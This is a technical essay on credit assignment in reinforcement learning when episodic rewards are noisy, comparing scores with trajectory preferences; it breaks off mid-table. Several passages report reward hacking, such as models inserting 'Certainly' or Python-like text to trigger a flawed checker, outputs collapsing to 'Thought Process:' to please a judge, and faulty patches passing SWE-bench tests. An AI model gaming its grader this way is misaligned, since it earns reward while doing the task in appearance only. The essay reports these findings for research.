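# Credit assignment from whole-trajectory preferences when episodic rewards are noisy

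## Returns, preferences and the problem of crediting steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. When the reward arrives long after the actions that produced it, the training algorithm must determine which actions deserve the credit. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They also report that the field still has no settled mathematical definition of credit.

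Crediting individual steps gets harder when the reward comes only once, at the end of the task, and is unreliable. One proposed remedy is to ask which of two complete attempts went better instead of asking for a score. Evidence that comparisons can match scores is not evidence that they beat scores when the scores are noisy, though people often conflate the two claims.

### One task, thirty steps

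*Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that makes slide presentations. It makes one tool call per turn, from the first research to the finished deck, and an attempt takes more than thirty actions. One complete attempt is an episode, and its full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, τ. The state $s_t$ is what the agent faces at step t (the brief, the search results so far, the slides already made), and the action $a_t$ is the tool call it makes there. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, usually a neural network that puts a probability on each option.

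Suppose a grader looks at the finished deck and gives it 6 out of 10. That single number is the episodic return. In the textbook setting every step has a reward $r_t$ of its own, and the reward-to-go from step t is the sum of everything still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here T is the last step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Many papers also call the reward-to-go the "return". Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that γ is commonly 1 for language models because the episodes are finite.

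The reward-to-go depends on luck and later choices as well as on the action at step t, so the definitions below use averages. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected reward-to-go when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected reward-to-go when the policy also chooses the action at s. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the step credit needed for training. Suppose that at step 3 the agent fetches the client's new annual report half the time and reuses last year's the other half. Decks built on the new report average 7.5 and decks built on the old one average 4.5, so the state is worth 6, fetching has an advantage of +1.5 and reusing has an advantage of −1.5.

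If the agent instead receives only the final grade, every reward except the last is zero. With γ = 1, $G_t$ equals 6 at every step, so the call that fetched the right figures and the call that set them in an unreadable font get the same return. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes how, in long agent tasks, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

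Averaging over many episodes can still separate the contributions of individual steps. The reward-to-go is an unbiased estimate of the action value, but it has high variance because the effects of all other differences between episodes have to average out. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) describe the difficulty algebraically in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. If the score is the sum of thirty step rewards, one episode gives one equation in up to thirty unknowns, which is not enough to recover the individual rewards. More episodes give more independent equations, provided the agent varies which actions it takes together.

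*Learning to Present* avoids this problem by scoring the deck after every action and using the change in quality as that action's reward. This requires a grader that can judge unfinished work, which many tasks lack.

### Three things called noise

The grade of 6 can mislead in several ways, and researchers use the word "noise" for all of them.

Measurement error is the gap between a deck's grade and its true quality. The same grader might give the same deck a 5 one day and a 7 another. The grader reports Y = R(τ) + ε, where R(τ) is the true quality and ε is the error, which averages to zero. Because the trajectory doesn't change, grading it several times and taking the mean reduces the error.

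Chance in the environment changes the deck itself. For example, if a website was down when the agent searched, the deck may be missing figures, and the grader is right to mark it low. Efroni and colleagues study this case, where the reward for each step is a random draw and the score is the exact sum of the draws. Regrading the same deck doesn't help, because the score already measures correctly what happened. Only further attempts can show whether the agent made a bad decision or was unlucky.

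A grader with systematic error is wrong in the same direction every time, so averaging more of its rewards gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera detects no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up.

Comparing trajectories addresses measurement error most directly. A grader in a harsh mood who sees two decks as a pair takes a point off both, so the difference between them stays the same. The grader also doesn't have to turn an impression into a number on a scale that may drift. There is some evidence that this helps. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains. Yu (2026),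 in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a single-author draft, found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 points more accurate when they compared outcomes than when they scored them one at a time.

Environmental chance affects comparisons, because a judge who sees a lucky deck beside an unlucky one will prefer the lucky one. It can do more harm to comparisons than to scores. Yu gives the example of one action that always earns a reward of 0 and another that gives 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action has a mean reward of −1.1, but it wins 90 percent of its comparisons and loses 10 percent, so its win rate (chance of winning minus chance of losing) is 0.8. An update that counts only wins and losses therefore moves the policy towards the risky action.

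Systematic error also remains if the judge has the same blind spot as the grader. Someone who watches the vacuum cleaner's camera feed will prefer the robot that hid the dirt. Someone who walks into the room will not, but that is because they have a better view, which they could also have used to give a better score.

### What a preference asserts

A trajectory preference is a label on a pair of trajectories that marks τ¹ as better than τ², τ² as better than τ¹, or, in some schemes, the two as tied. Wirth and colleagues treat the label as random because the judge can err. In their view, this is arguably the least demanding kind of feedback for the judge, who only has to compare the outcomes of complete attempts. But the algorithm receives only a label for which deck was better, often a single bit, and still has to find the tool calls responsible.

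To learn from such labels an algorithm needs a model of how quality turns into preference. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In its original form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and letting the score be β times the quality of a trajectory, gives

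$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^2))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constant β sets how reliably the judge prefers the better deck. The judge chooses at random when β = 0, and the error rate approaches zero as β grows. With β = 1, a deck one point better wins 73 percent of the time and a deck three points better wins 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Only the difference in quality enters the formula, so adding five points to every deck would not change the preferences.

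This assumes that mistakes occur mostly near ties and vanish as the gap widens, but tired or careless people can also get obvious pairs wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, however obvious the pair.

So far the formula says nothing about steps. The link comes from the additive assumption, that the quality of a trajectory is the sum of latent step rewards:

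$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)$$

"Latent" means that nobody observes these rewards, so they have to be inferred. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its latent step rewards in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With this sum in the Bradley–Terry formula, every preference between two whole decks constrains the rewards of single tool calls. Return decomposition makes the same assumption about scores and fits step rewards so that their sum matches the episodic return.

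Wirth and colleagues note that summing step rewards presupposes that the judge values each step by its current state and action alone (the Markov property), which can easily fail when the judge knows more about the state than the policy does. For example, if slide 4 of a deck contradicts slide 19, but either would be fine without the other, no fixed reward for writing slide 19 captures the fault unless the state at that point includes slide 4. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) drops the assumption and treats the reward as a function of the entire trajectory.

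If the state includes the whole history, the return can be written as a sum of per-step rewards. However, a reward of zero on every step except the last, which receives all of R(τ), also satisfies this assumption, and it gives the agent no information about steps 1 to 29.

Even when the latent step rewards are correct, a reinforcement learning algorithm still has to estimate advantages from them. Fetching the annual report may earn no reward at step 3 but lead to one at step 12, and the algorithm has to credit the earlier choice for that later reward.

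### Where the comparison comes from

Suppose the two decks have true qualities of 7 and 6, and the grader gives them 5.5 and 6.8. A score-derived comparison, which ranks the decks by their grades, puts the worse deck first. If the grader's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, this method misranks such a pair about 36 percent of the time. The ranking adds no information to the grades and discards the size of the gap between them. It may still make training more stable, because an extreme grade has less influence, but that benefit comes from using the same evidence differently.

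An independent comparison adds new evidence because a second judge, who looks at both decks without seeing the grades, may make different mistakes from the grader. Most of the argument that preferences can correct a noisy score depends on such comparisons.

Many experiments instead use a simulated judge who ranks trajectories by the true reward, which the experimenters know because they built the task. Christiano and colleagues used both hired contractors, who watched video clips, and a synthetic judge who always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, starts from the true reward and adds deliberate faults, such as flipping 10 percent of the labels. Experiments with simulated judges can show that an algorithm learns about as well from comparisons as from scores, but they include no noisy grader,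 so they cannot show that real judges compare better than real graders score. Christiano and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well as training on the true reward, and on some tasks human feedback did better. They suggest that the feedback may have given the agent better guidance along the way, an explanation that doesn't involve noisy scores.

### From preference learning to language-model agents

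Preference-based reinforcement learning took shape around 2012, when Fürnkranz and colleagues gave it a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and tested it with preferences computed from the utilities of trajectories. Other early work asked people to judge whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues instead used clips of one to two seconds, and gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work for less than ten times the human time. Short clips also make credit assignment easier because they contain fewer actions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses whole trajectories, hypothesizes that the harder credit assignment problem explains the noise in its results.

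Wirth and colleagues covered temporal credit assignment in part of their 2017 survey, and Novoseller and colleagues later made it central to an algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling. In each round, the agent makes two attempts and receives one preference between them. Novoseller and colleagues fit a reward model to these preferences and describe it as a solution to the credit assignment problem, a term they take from earlier work. They also proved what they believed to be the first guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning that the agent's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. A year later, Efroni and colleagues studied the numerical counterpart, trajectory feedback, in which the agent sees the total reward for each episode instead of preferences.

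With language models, feedback on finished work then became the norm. In Zhang's account, training from human preferences in 2022 and 2023 dealt with single replies of about 500 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). Later training rewarded correct final answers to mathematical problems, after reasoning that could exceed 30,000 tokens. Agents that browse, call tools and write software now work through 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, still with one verdict at the end. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models estimate credit from the full observed return. Alternatives are multiplying, however, and Zhang counts 56 papers between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit. The more recent *TrajEvolve* (2026) classifies each step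 only as necessary or redundant, on the ground that the true value of a step's numerical credit is practically unobtainable.

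## How noise in the return damages credit for individual steps

Suppose the grader gives 8 to a deck whose true quality is 6. No tool call caused the +2 error, but the learning algorithm receives only the 8 and must use it to assign credit to each step. A policy gradient applies the error to all thirty steps. Return decomposition assigns most of it to steps whose effects are hard to distinguish in the data. Methods that score attempts in groups also spread part of the error to the other attempts in the group.

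### The same error at every step

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, so that well-scored actions become more probable. For each step, let

$$\psi_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

be the direction in which a small change of θ raises the log-probability of action $a_t$ fastest. Statisticians call $\psi_t$ the score function, though it has nothing to do with the grader's score. The simplest update adds up these directions and multiplies the sum by the grade:

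$$\hat g = Y\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi_t = \big(R(\tau)+\varepsilon\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi_t$$

If the error ε averages zero and is independent of the trajectory, then $E[\varepsilon\sum_t\psi_t] = E[\varepsilon]\,E[\sum_t\psi_t] = 0$. The expected update is therefore the same as with perfect grades. What changes is the scatter around it. Summed over all parameters, the error adds a variance of

$$\sigma^2\, E\Big\|\sum_{t}\psi_t\Big\|^2 = \sigma^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\|\psi_t\|^2$$

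where σ² is the variance of ε. The equality holds because $\psi_t$ averages zero given everything that happened before step t, so the cross-products between different steps vanish. No term in the sum is negative, so extra steps can only add variance. If the steps are of similar size, an episode twice as long has twice the added variance. Many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average grade, before multiplying. This reduces the variance that comes from R, but it can't remove ε, which no baseline can predict.

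If a single parameter (the log-odds of fetching) controls the choice of the agent that fetches the new annual report half the time, then $\psi_t$ is +½ when it fetches and −½ when it doesn't. Fetching is worth 3 points, so the expected update is 3 × ¼ = 0.75. Grader noise with a standard deviation of 2 adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 × ½ = 1 to each episode's update. For a choice worth 0.3 points, the expected update is 0.075, about a thirteenth of that standard deviation.

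### The price in attempts

Averaging over more episodes recovers the signal, at a cost that is easy to calculate. Suppose the grader now marks decks out of 100, and one action raises the quality by 1 point. The agent takes it in a random half of n attempts, and the experimenter compares the mean grades of the two halves. Let v be the variance that all the other steps contribute to the quality of a deck. Each half has n/2 attempts, so the difference between the means has variance

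$$\frac{v+\sigma^2}{n/2}+\frac{v+\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4(v+\sigma^2)}{n}$$

For a standard error of 0.5, half the size of the effect, the variance of the estimate has to equal 0.25, which gives n = 16(v + σ²). With v = 25 and perfect grades, the comparison takes 400 attempts. With a grader whose noise has standard deviation σ = 10, it takes 2,000.

Judging one step by the quality of a whole deck takes 400 attempts even with perfect grades. Regrading reduces only the additional attempts needed because of grader error. Four independent grades per deck cut the error variance from 100 to 25 and the number of decks from 2,000 to 800, though the grader now has to give 3,200 grades. The effect of the noise also depends on its size relative to v. With σ = 2, the requirement is 464 attempts, only 16 percent more than with perfect grades. In a longer task, more steps usually contribute to v, so a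 grader error of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the total variance.

### Fitting step rewards to a noisy return

Return decomposition tries to remove v by accounting for the other steps. Its loss is the squared gap between the return and the sum of the predicted step rewards $\hat r$:

$$L = E\Big[\Big(Y - \sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the simplest case every kind of step has one unknown reward. Let X be a table with a row for each trajectory and a column for each kind of step, whose entries count how often the step occurs. The returns are then Y = Xr + ε, where r lists the true step rewards. Ordinary least squares gives an unbiased estimate of r whose errors have covariance

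$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat r) = \sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$$

The variance v drops out if the additive assumption holds and X includes every step that matters. If the agent also varies its steps independently, the 2,000 attempts fall to about 1,600. With perfect grades, it needs roughly as many varied attempts as there are unknown rewards. Return decomposition can therefore solve the problem of equal credit, but it does not remove the grader's error.

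The inverse matrix determines which steps absorb that error. Suppose that in 100 decks, the agent both downloads the client's logo and applies the client's colours in 48, does neither in 48, only downloads the logo in two and only applies the colours in two. The decks are otherwise the same, and the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 2. The fit then estimates the combined reward of the two steps with a standard error of 0.41. But only the last four decks distinguish one step's reward from the other's, so the estimated difference has a standard error of 2.0. If the agent had taken each step in half the decks, independently of the other, that figure would be 0.57. Errors in those four grades can make one step look excellent and the other harmful while the estimate of their sum stays about right. If the two steps always occur together, $X^\top X$ has no inverse and even perfect grades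 can't separate their rewards.

Neural networks face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem ill-posed because there are far fewer returns than steps. Their method draws a random subset of K steps from a trajectory of length T, adds up the predicted rewards for that subset, multiplies by T/K and fits the result to the full return. They prove that, on average, this loss equals the ordinary one plus a penalty:

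$$T^2\cdot \operatorname{Var}_t\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big]\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

The penalty applies to the variance of rewards across the steps of one trajectory, so it favours smooth rewards. It disappears when K = T. When K = 1 and trajectories have equal length, each step's reward becomes the average return of the trajectories that contain it, divided by T. Ren and colleagues used K = 64 for tasks of up to 1,000 steps, which reduces the penalty's weight to about 1.5 percent of its value at K = 1.

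Such a penalty should also damp the swings between logo and colours, but it would flatten real differences between steps too. Ren and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their returns had no noise. They used simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, hid the step rewards and gave the agent the exact sum of those rewards at the end. Over 30 runs per method, the penalised version beat the unpenalised one in most tasks.

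Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, cut each trajectory in two at a random point c instead. A recurrent network, which reads the steps in order, learns a value $\hat R$ for each piece by minimising

$$\big(\hat R(\tau_{0:c})+\hat R(\tau_{c:T})-R(\tau)\big)^2$$

A step's reward is the trajectory's predicted value after that step minus its predicted value before it. A second network learns to predict these differences from the current state and action alone. The method needed fewer interactions to learn than Ren and colleagues' method in most of seven MuJoCo tasks, and one to five cuts worked best. These returns were also exact sums. Noise could matter more for this method, because each step reward is a small difference between two predictions fitted to whole returns, and their errors may not cancel.

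### One wrong grade in a group

Many language models now learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no model of step rewards. The current policy makes G attempts at the same task, and attempt i receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{Y_i-\operatorname{mean}(Y_1,\dots,Y_G)}{\operatorname{std}(Y_1,\dots,Y_G)}$$

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. Suppose eight decks deserve grades of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, but the grader mistakenly gives the worst one a 10. The mean rises from 6 to 6.75 and the standard deviation from 1.22 to 1.56.

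| True quality | Advantage with correct grades | Advantage after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (graded 10) | −1.63 | +2.08 |
| 5 | −0.82 | −1.12 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| 7 | +0.82 | +0.16 |
| 8 | +1.63 | +0.80 |

The grader marks seven of the eight decks correctly, but its error on the other one changes the credit for all seven. The best deck loses half its advantage, and the two average decks now count as failures. Even if grades had no upper limit, the wrongly graded deck's advantage would be bounded, because no advantage in a group of G attempts can exceed √(G−1), or 2.65 for eight attempts. But a high enough grade for that deck would make every other advantage negative.

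Advantages easily reach that ceiling when rewards are pass/fail. If all eight attempts fail, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. If the checker passes one of them by mistake, every token of that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and every token of the others gets −0.38. A false pass therefore has its greatest effect on hard tasks, where few attempts really succeed.

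Random errors in pass/fail marks also differ from the zero-mean error in the policy-gradient derivation, because they shrink the gap between the average marks of right and wrong answers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) consider a checker that passes wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and fails right ones with probability ρ⁻, which reduces the gap from 1 to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If it passes 10 percent of wrong answers and fails 20 percent of right ones, the gap is 0.7. They prove that when training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, such noise lowers the success rate at which training settles, so extra training can't make up the loss.

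*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an experiment with these rates. One of its two corrections subtracts 0.1 from each mark and divides by 0.7, which restores the correct average. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen and Llama models trained with either correction did better than models trained without one, and came close to models trained on clean marks. Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the random part of each mark, so this kind of correction can't recover lost information.

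The effect of noise also depends on how the errors cluster. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In one version, they inverted every test result for a whole group of attempts with probability p. Apart from the effect of a small formatting penalty, inverting a group changes each advantage A to −A, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which has the correct sign when p is below one half. In other versions, they inverted results for single attempts or single tests. The expected reward of each answer is the same in all versions, but scattered errors also distort the mean and spread of the group's rewards.

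Without noise, Qwen3 8B reached a best validation reward of 0.900. At p = 0.10, the best reward was 0.891 with whole-group errors, 0.864 with errors in single attempts and 0.854 with errors in single tests. The last two figures each come from two runs. With whole-group errors at 20 percent, the loss was under one percentage point, though the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B with independently flipped pass/fail verdicts on single programs, with five runs per setting. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. First-attempt success was 20.8 percent with clean verdicts. When the false-pass and false-failure rates summed to 0.7, it was 16.0 percent if false failures dominated and 14.6 percent if false passes did. When the rates summed to 1, the model learned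 nothing, and above 1 it collapsed.

The choice of model makes the milder results hard to interpret. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, though test problems in Qwen's training data may be part of it. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance of noise may come from abilities the model had before this training.

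### Equal credit with a perfect score

GRPO can credit the wrong steps even without this noise, because it gives every token the same advantage. Lou, Xu and colleagues isolated that error in a controlled experiment in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (July 2026). Their artificial task has H independent steps. At each step, the agent chooses among 100,000 actions, a few of which earn a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and the return is the exact sum of these rewards. The policy is a table with a separate entry for each action at each step. The good actions start out somewhat more probable than the others, to imitate a model that already has some knowledge.

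Lou and colleagues trained this policy for 8,000 updates with two methods, averaging results over ten random seeds. The first method gave every step the group-normalised advantage of its whole trajectory, as GRPO does. The second credited each step with its own reward. Step-level credit performed better in every setting, and the gap grew with longer trajectories, fewer good actions and smaller groups. They plot the gap but give no figures for it.

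This is the variance v from the sample-size example. The rewards of the other H − 1 steps are correct, but they are noise in the credit for the step in question. A longer trajectory adds more of this noise, and a smaller group averages out less of it. A better grader wouldn't reduce it, because the rewards are already correct. In this task, a step's own reward is ideal credit because the steps don't affect one another, but in most real tasks an early action also changes what later ones can achieve.

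Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in real training. Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in well-rewarded answers from a small Qwen model, and it marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint over the first 50 updates. One successful solution from a larger Qwen model contained a broken formula and stray text in another language, yet every token in it received an advantage of 2.6458 (√7), the value when only one of eight attempts succeeds.

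They then reduced the positive credit of tokens that were much rarer than expected under the model. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO across four models. In a separate test on the smallest model, reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens equally gave 27.0 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for the targeted version. But rarity is only a proxy for error, so the gain doesn't measure how much harm the wrongly credited tokens did.

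### Errors that depend on the trajectory

So far the error has been independent of what the agent did. Suppose instead that the grader gives 2 extra points to any deck with animated charts. Write b(τ) for the average error on trajectory τ. The expected policy gradient is then

$$E\Big[\big(R(\tau)+b(\tau)\big)\sum_t\psi_t\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, E\big[R(\tau)+b(\tau)\big]$$

The agent improves the sum of quality and bias, no matter how many episodes it averages over. Return decomposition would credit the animation step with 2 extra points, or divide those points between it and any steps that usually accompany it.

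Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer, and introduced controlled errors into the checker. Random error rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in one common format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

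Checkers that passed wrong answers did lasting damage. When answers close to the right one counted as correct, the false-pass rate rose to nearly 100 percent within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed, the models put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving too early. When "python" was the passing word, they began to write Python-like code, which they couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a correct checker.

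A single word triggered the false reward, but the policy gradient also credited everything that appeared with that word. "Certainly" usually appeared with ordinary working, while "python" appeared with code instead of working. The error rate before training predicted little, since total collapse could occur even when that rate was very low. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start, multiplied by the advantage of the attempts that contained it. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

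Real graders have such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. By the end of the run, 94 percent of the outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in both how many errors they made and what kind.

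A systematic error is this destructive only if the policy can trigger it. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on other problems barely changed.

A wrong answer key is harder to tolerate than random flips. It rejects every correct solution to a question and rewards one particular mistake, often one that the model already tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes earlier reports of robustness to supposedly wrong answer keys that were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4 percent of the keys in one such set were correct. With those removed, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction designed for random flips failed even with the true error rates, because it assumes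 that errors are equally likely on every question.

Nearly all of these experiments concern a single answer to a single question. For agents that work through many steps, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders but no studies of training with those graders. In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software-repair tasks, an automated attacker found faulty patches that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks.

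## When a comparison tells more than a noisy score

Suppose two decks differ in true quality by Δ. A grader can score both, or a judge who hasn't seen the grades can pick the one that seems better. Whether the learner finds out more about Δ from the scores or from the judge's choice depends on how noisy the grader is and how reliably the judge prefers the better deck. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about Δ. It is high when a small change in Δ would noticeably change how likely each possible observation is. It adds up over independent observations, and one divided by the total is the lowest variance an unbiased estimate of Δ can have.

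### One comparison against two scores

Suppose each score carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two scores then averages Δ and has variance 2σ². For a normal measurement the information is one over the variance:

$$I_{\text{scores}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an independent judge prefers the better deck with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. When Δ changes slightly, p changes at the rate βp(1−p). The label itself is a yes or no with variance p(1−p). The information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

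$$I_{\text{comparison}} = \frac{\big(\beta\,p(1-p)\big)^2}{p(1-p)} = \beta^2 p(1-p)$$

Near a tie, p is one half, so a comparison gives β²/4 of information about the gap. Two noisy scores give 1/(2σ²), which is less than this when σ is larger than √2/β, or 1.41 when β = 1. With the same β and a gap of 3 points, p is 0.953 and p(1−p) is only 0.045, so the comparison gives more information than the two scores only if σ is above about 3.33.

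| True gap Δ | Chance of preferring the better deck | Information in one comparison | Comparison tells more when σ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 8.67 |

The threshold rises because comparisons saturate. A judge with β = 1 picks the better deck 95 percent of the time at a gap of 3 and 98 percent of the time at a gap of 4, so one more win hardly helps to tell those gaps apart. The win probability changes much more between gaps of 0 and 1, from 50 to 73 percent. Labels are therefore most informative when they are close to coin flips, and a run of evenly split labels is good evidence that two decks are nearly equal. Scores measure every gap with the same precision. With σ = 2, each pair of scores carries Fisher information of 0.125, so estimating a small gap with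 a standard error of 0.5 takes 32 pairs. The same estimate takes about 16 comparisons.

The analysis so far concerns estimating the size of the gap. Learning only the order is easier, and the comparison does better at it. With σ = 2, ranking two decks 3 points apart by their grades gets the order wrong 14 percent of the time, while the judge with β = 1 gets it wrong 5 percent of the time, even though the grades carry almost three times as much information about the size of the gap. For ordering alone, the comparison is more accurate once σ exceeds about 1.13 near a tie and 1.27 at a gap of 3. The threshold of 3.33 therefore matters more to a method that fits magnitudes, such as return decomposition, than to one that only ranks attempts.

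The calculation also weighs one comparison against two scores, which seems fair if looking at two decks takes twice as long as looking at one. If a comparison takes only as long as a single score, the near-tie threshold for β = 1 falls to 1 with two decks. It is 1.32 with eight nearly equal decks and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and it approaches 1.41 as the number of decks grows.

The case for comparisons rests on the empirical claim that people or models make smaller errors when they compare than when they score. These formulas do not by themselves show that comparisons are better. For example, a careless judge with β = 0.5 has a near-tie threshold of 2.83.

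### Ranking the grader's own scores

A comparison computed from grades gives no information about the true qualities beyond what the grades already give. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that applies to any computation on the grades.

With Gaussian noise the loss is easy to calculate. The probability that the grades rank the pair correctly is Φ(Δ/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Near a tie its slope is 1/(2σ√π), and the label's variance is ¼, so

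$$I_{\text{ranked}} = \frac{1/(4\pi\sigma^2)}{1/4} = \frac{1}{\pi\sigma^2} = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

When the gap between two trajectories' expected returns is near zero, ranking keeps 2/π of the information, or about 64 percent, so a learner needs 57 percent more pairs to make up for the loss. Ranking loses more information as the gap widens. With σ = 2 and a gap of 3, it keeps 42 percent.

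Ranking can still help a learner that uses the scores badly. The policy gradient averages terms weighted by the raw score, which is close to optimal for Gaussian noise but works poorly when some errors are huge. Suppose the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 1 on nineteen decks out of twenty and 10 on the twentieth. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 11.9, most of which comes from the rare bad grades. When the true gap between two decks is small, a learner that averages the score differences needs about 3.2 times as many pairs as one that counts which deck scored higher. This is consistent with the inequality, because a learner that modelled both kinds of error could do better than either.

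The eight decks from the previous section show the same thing on a small scale. If the grader types 100 instead of 10 for the worst deck, GRPO's normalisation gives the best deck an advantage of −0.32 and the two decks that deserve a 5 an advantage of −0.42, so the advantages barely distinguish high honest grades from low ones. Crediting each deck with its wins minus its losses, divided by seven, instead gives the best deck +0.71 and the two weak ones −0.86, the same as if the grader had typed 10. Ranking therefore limits the error's effect on the other decks, but the misgraded deck still comes out on top.

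Yu tested this on a bandit, a one-step problem with five actions, using 20 random seeds. With heavy-tailed noise, learning from raw scores found the best action in 18 runs, and learning from comparisons found it in all 20. Learning from GRPO's normalised scores also found it in all 20, so ranking had no advantage over ordinary rescaling in this test. When Yu multiplied the rewards by 1,000, the raw-score learner succeeded in only 14 runs, a problem caused by scale rather than noise.

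### People who compare and people who score

If people compared two items by scoring each in their head and reporting the larger, the data processing inequality would imply that their comparisons contain no more information than their scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people do this. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by ranking each worker's consecutive answers, counting a tie as half an error.

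Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring then ranking | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
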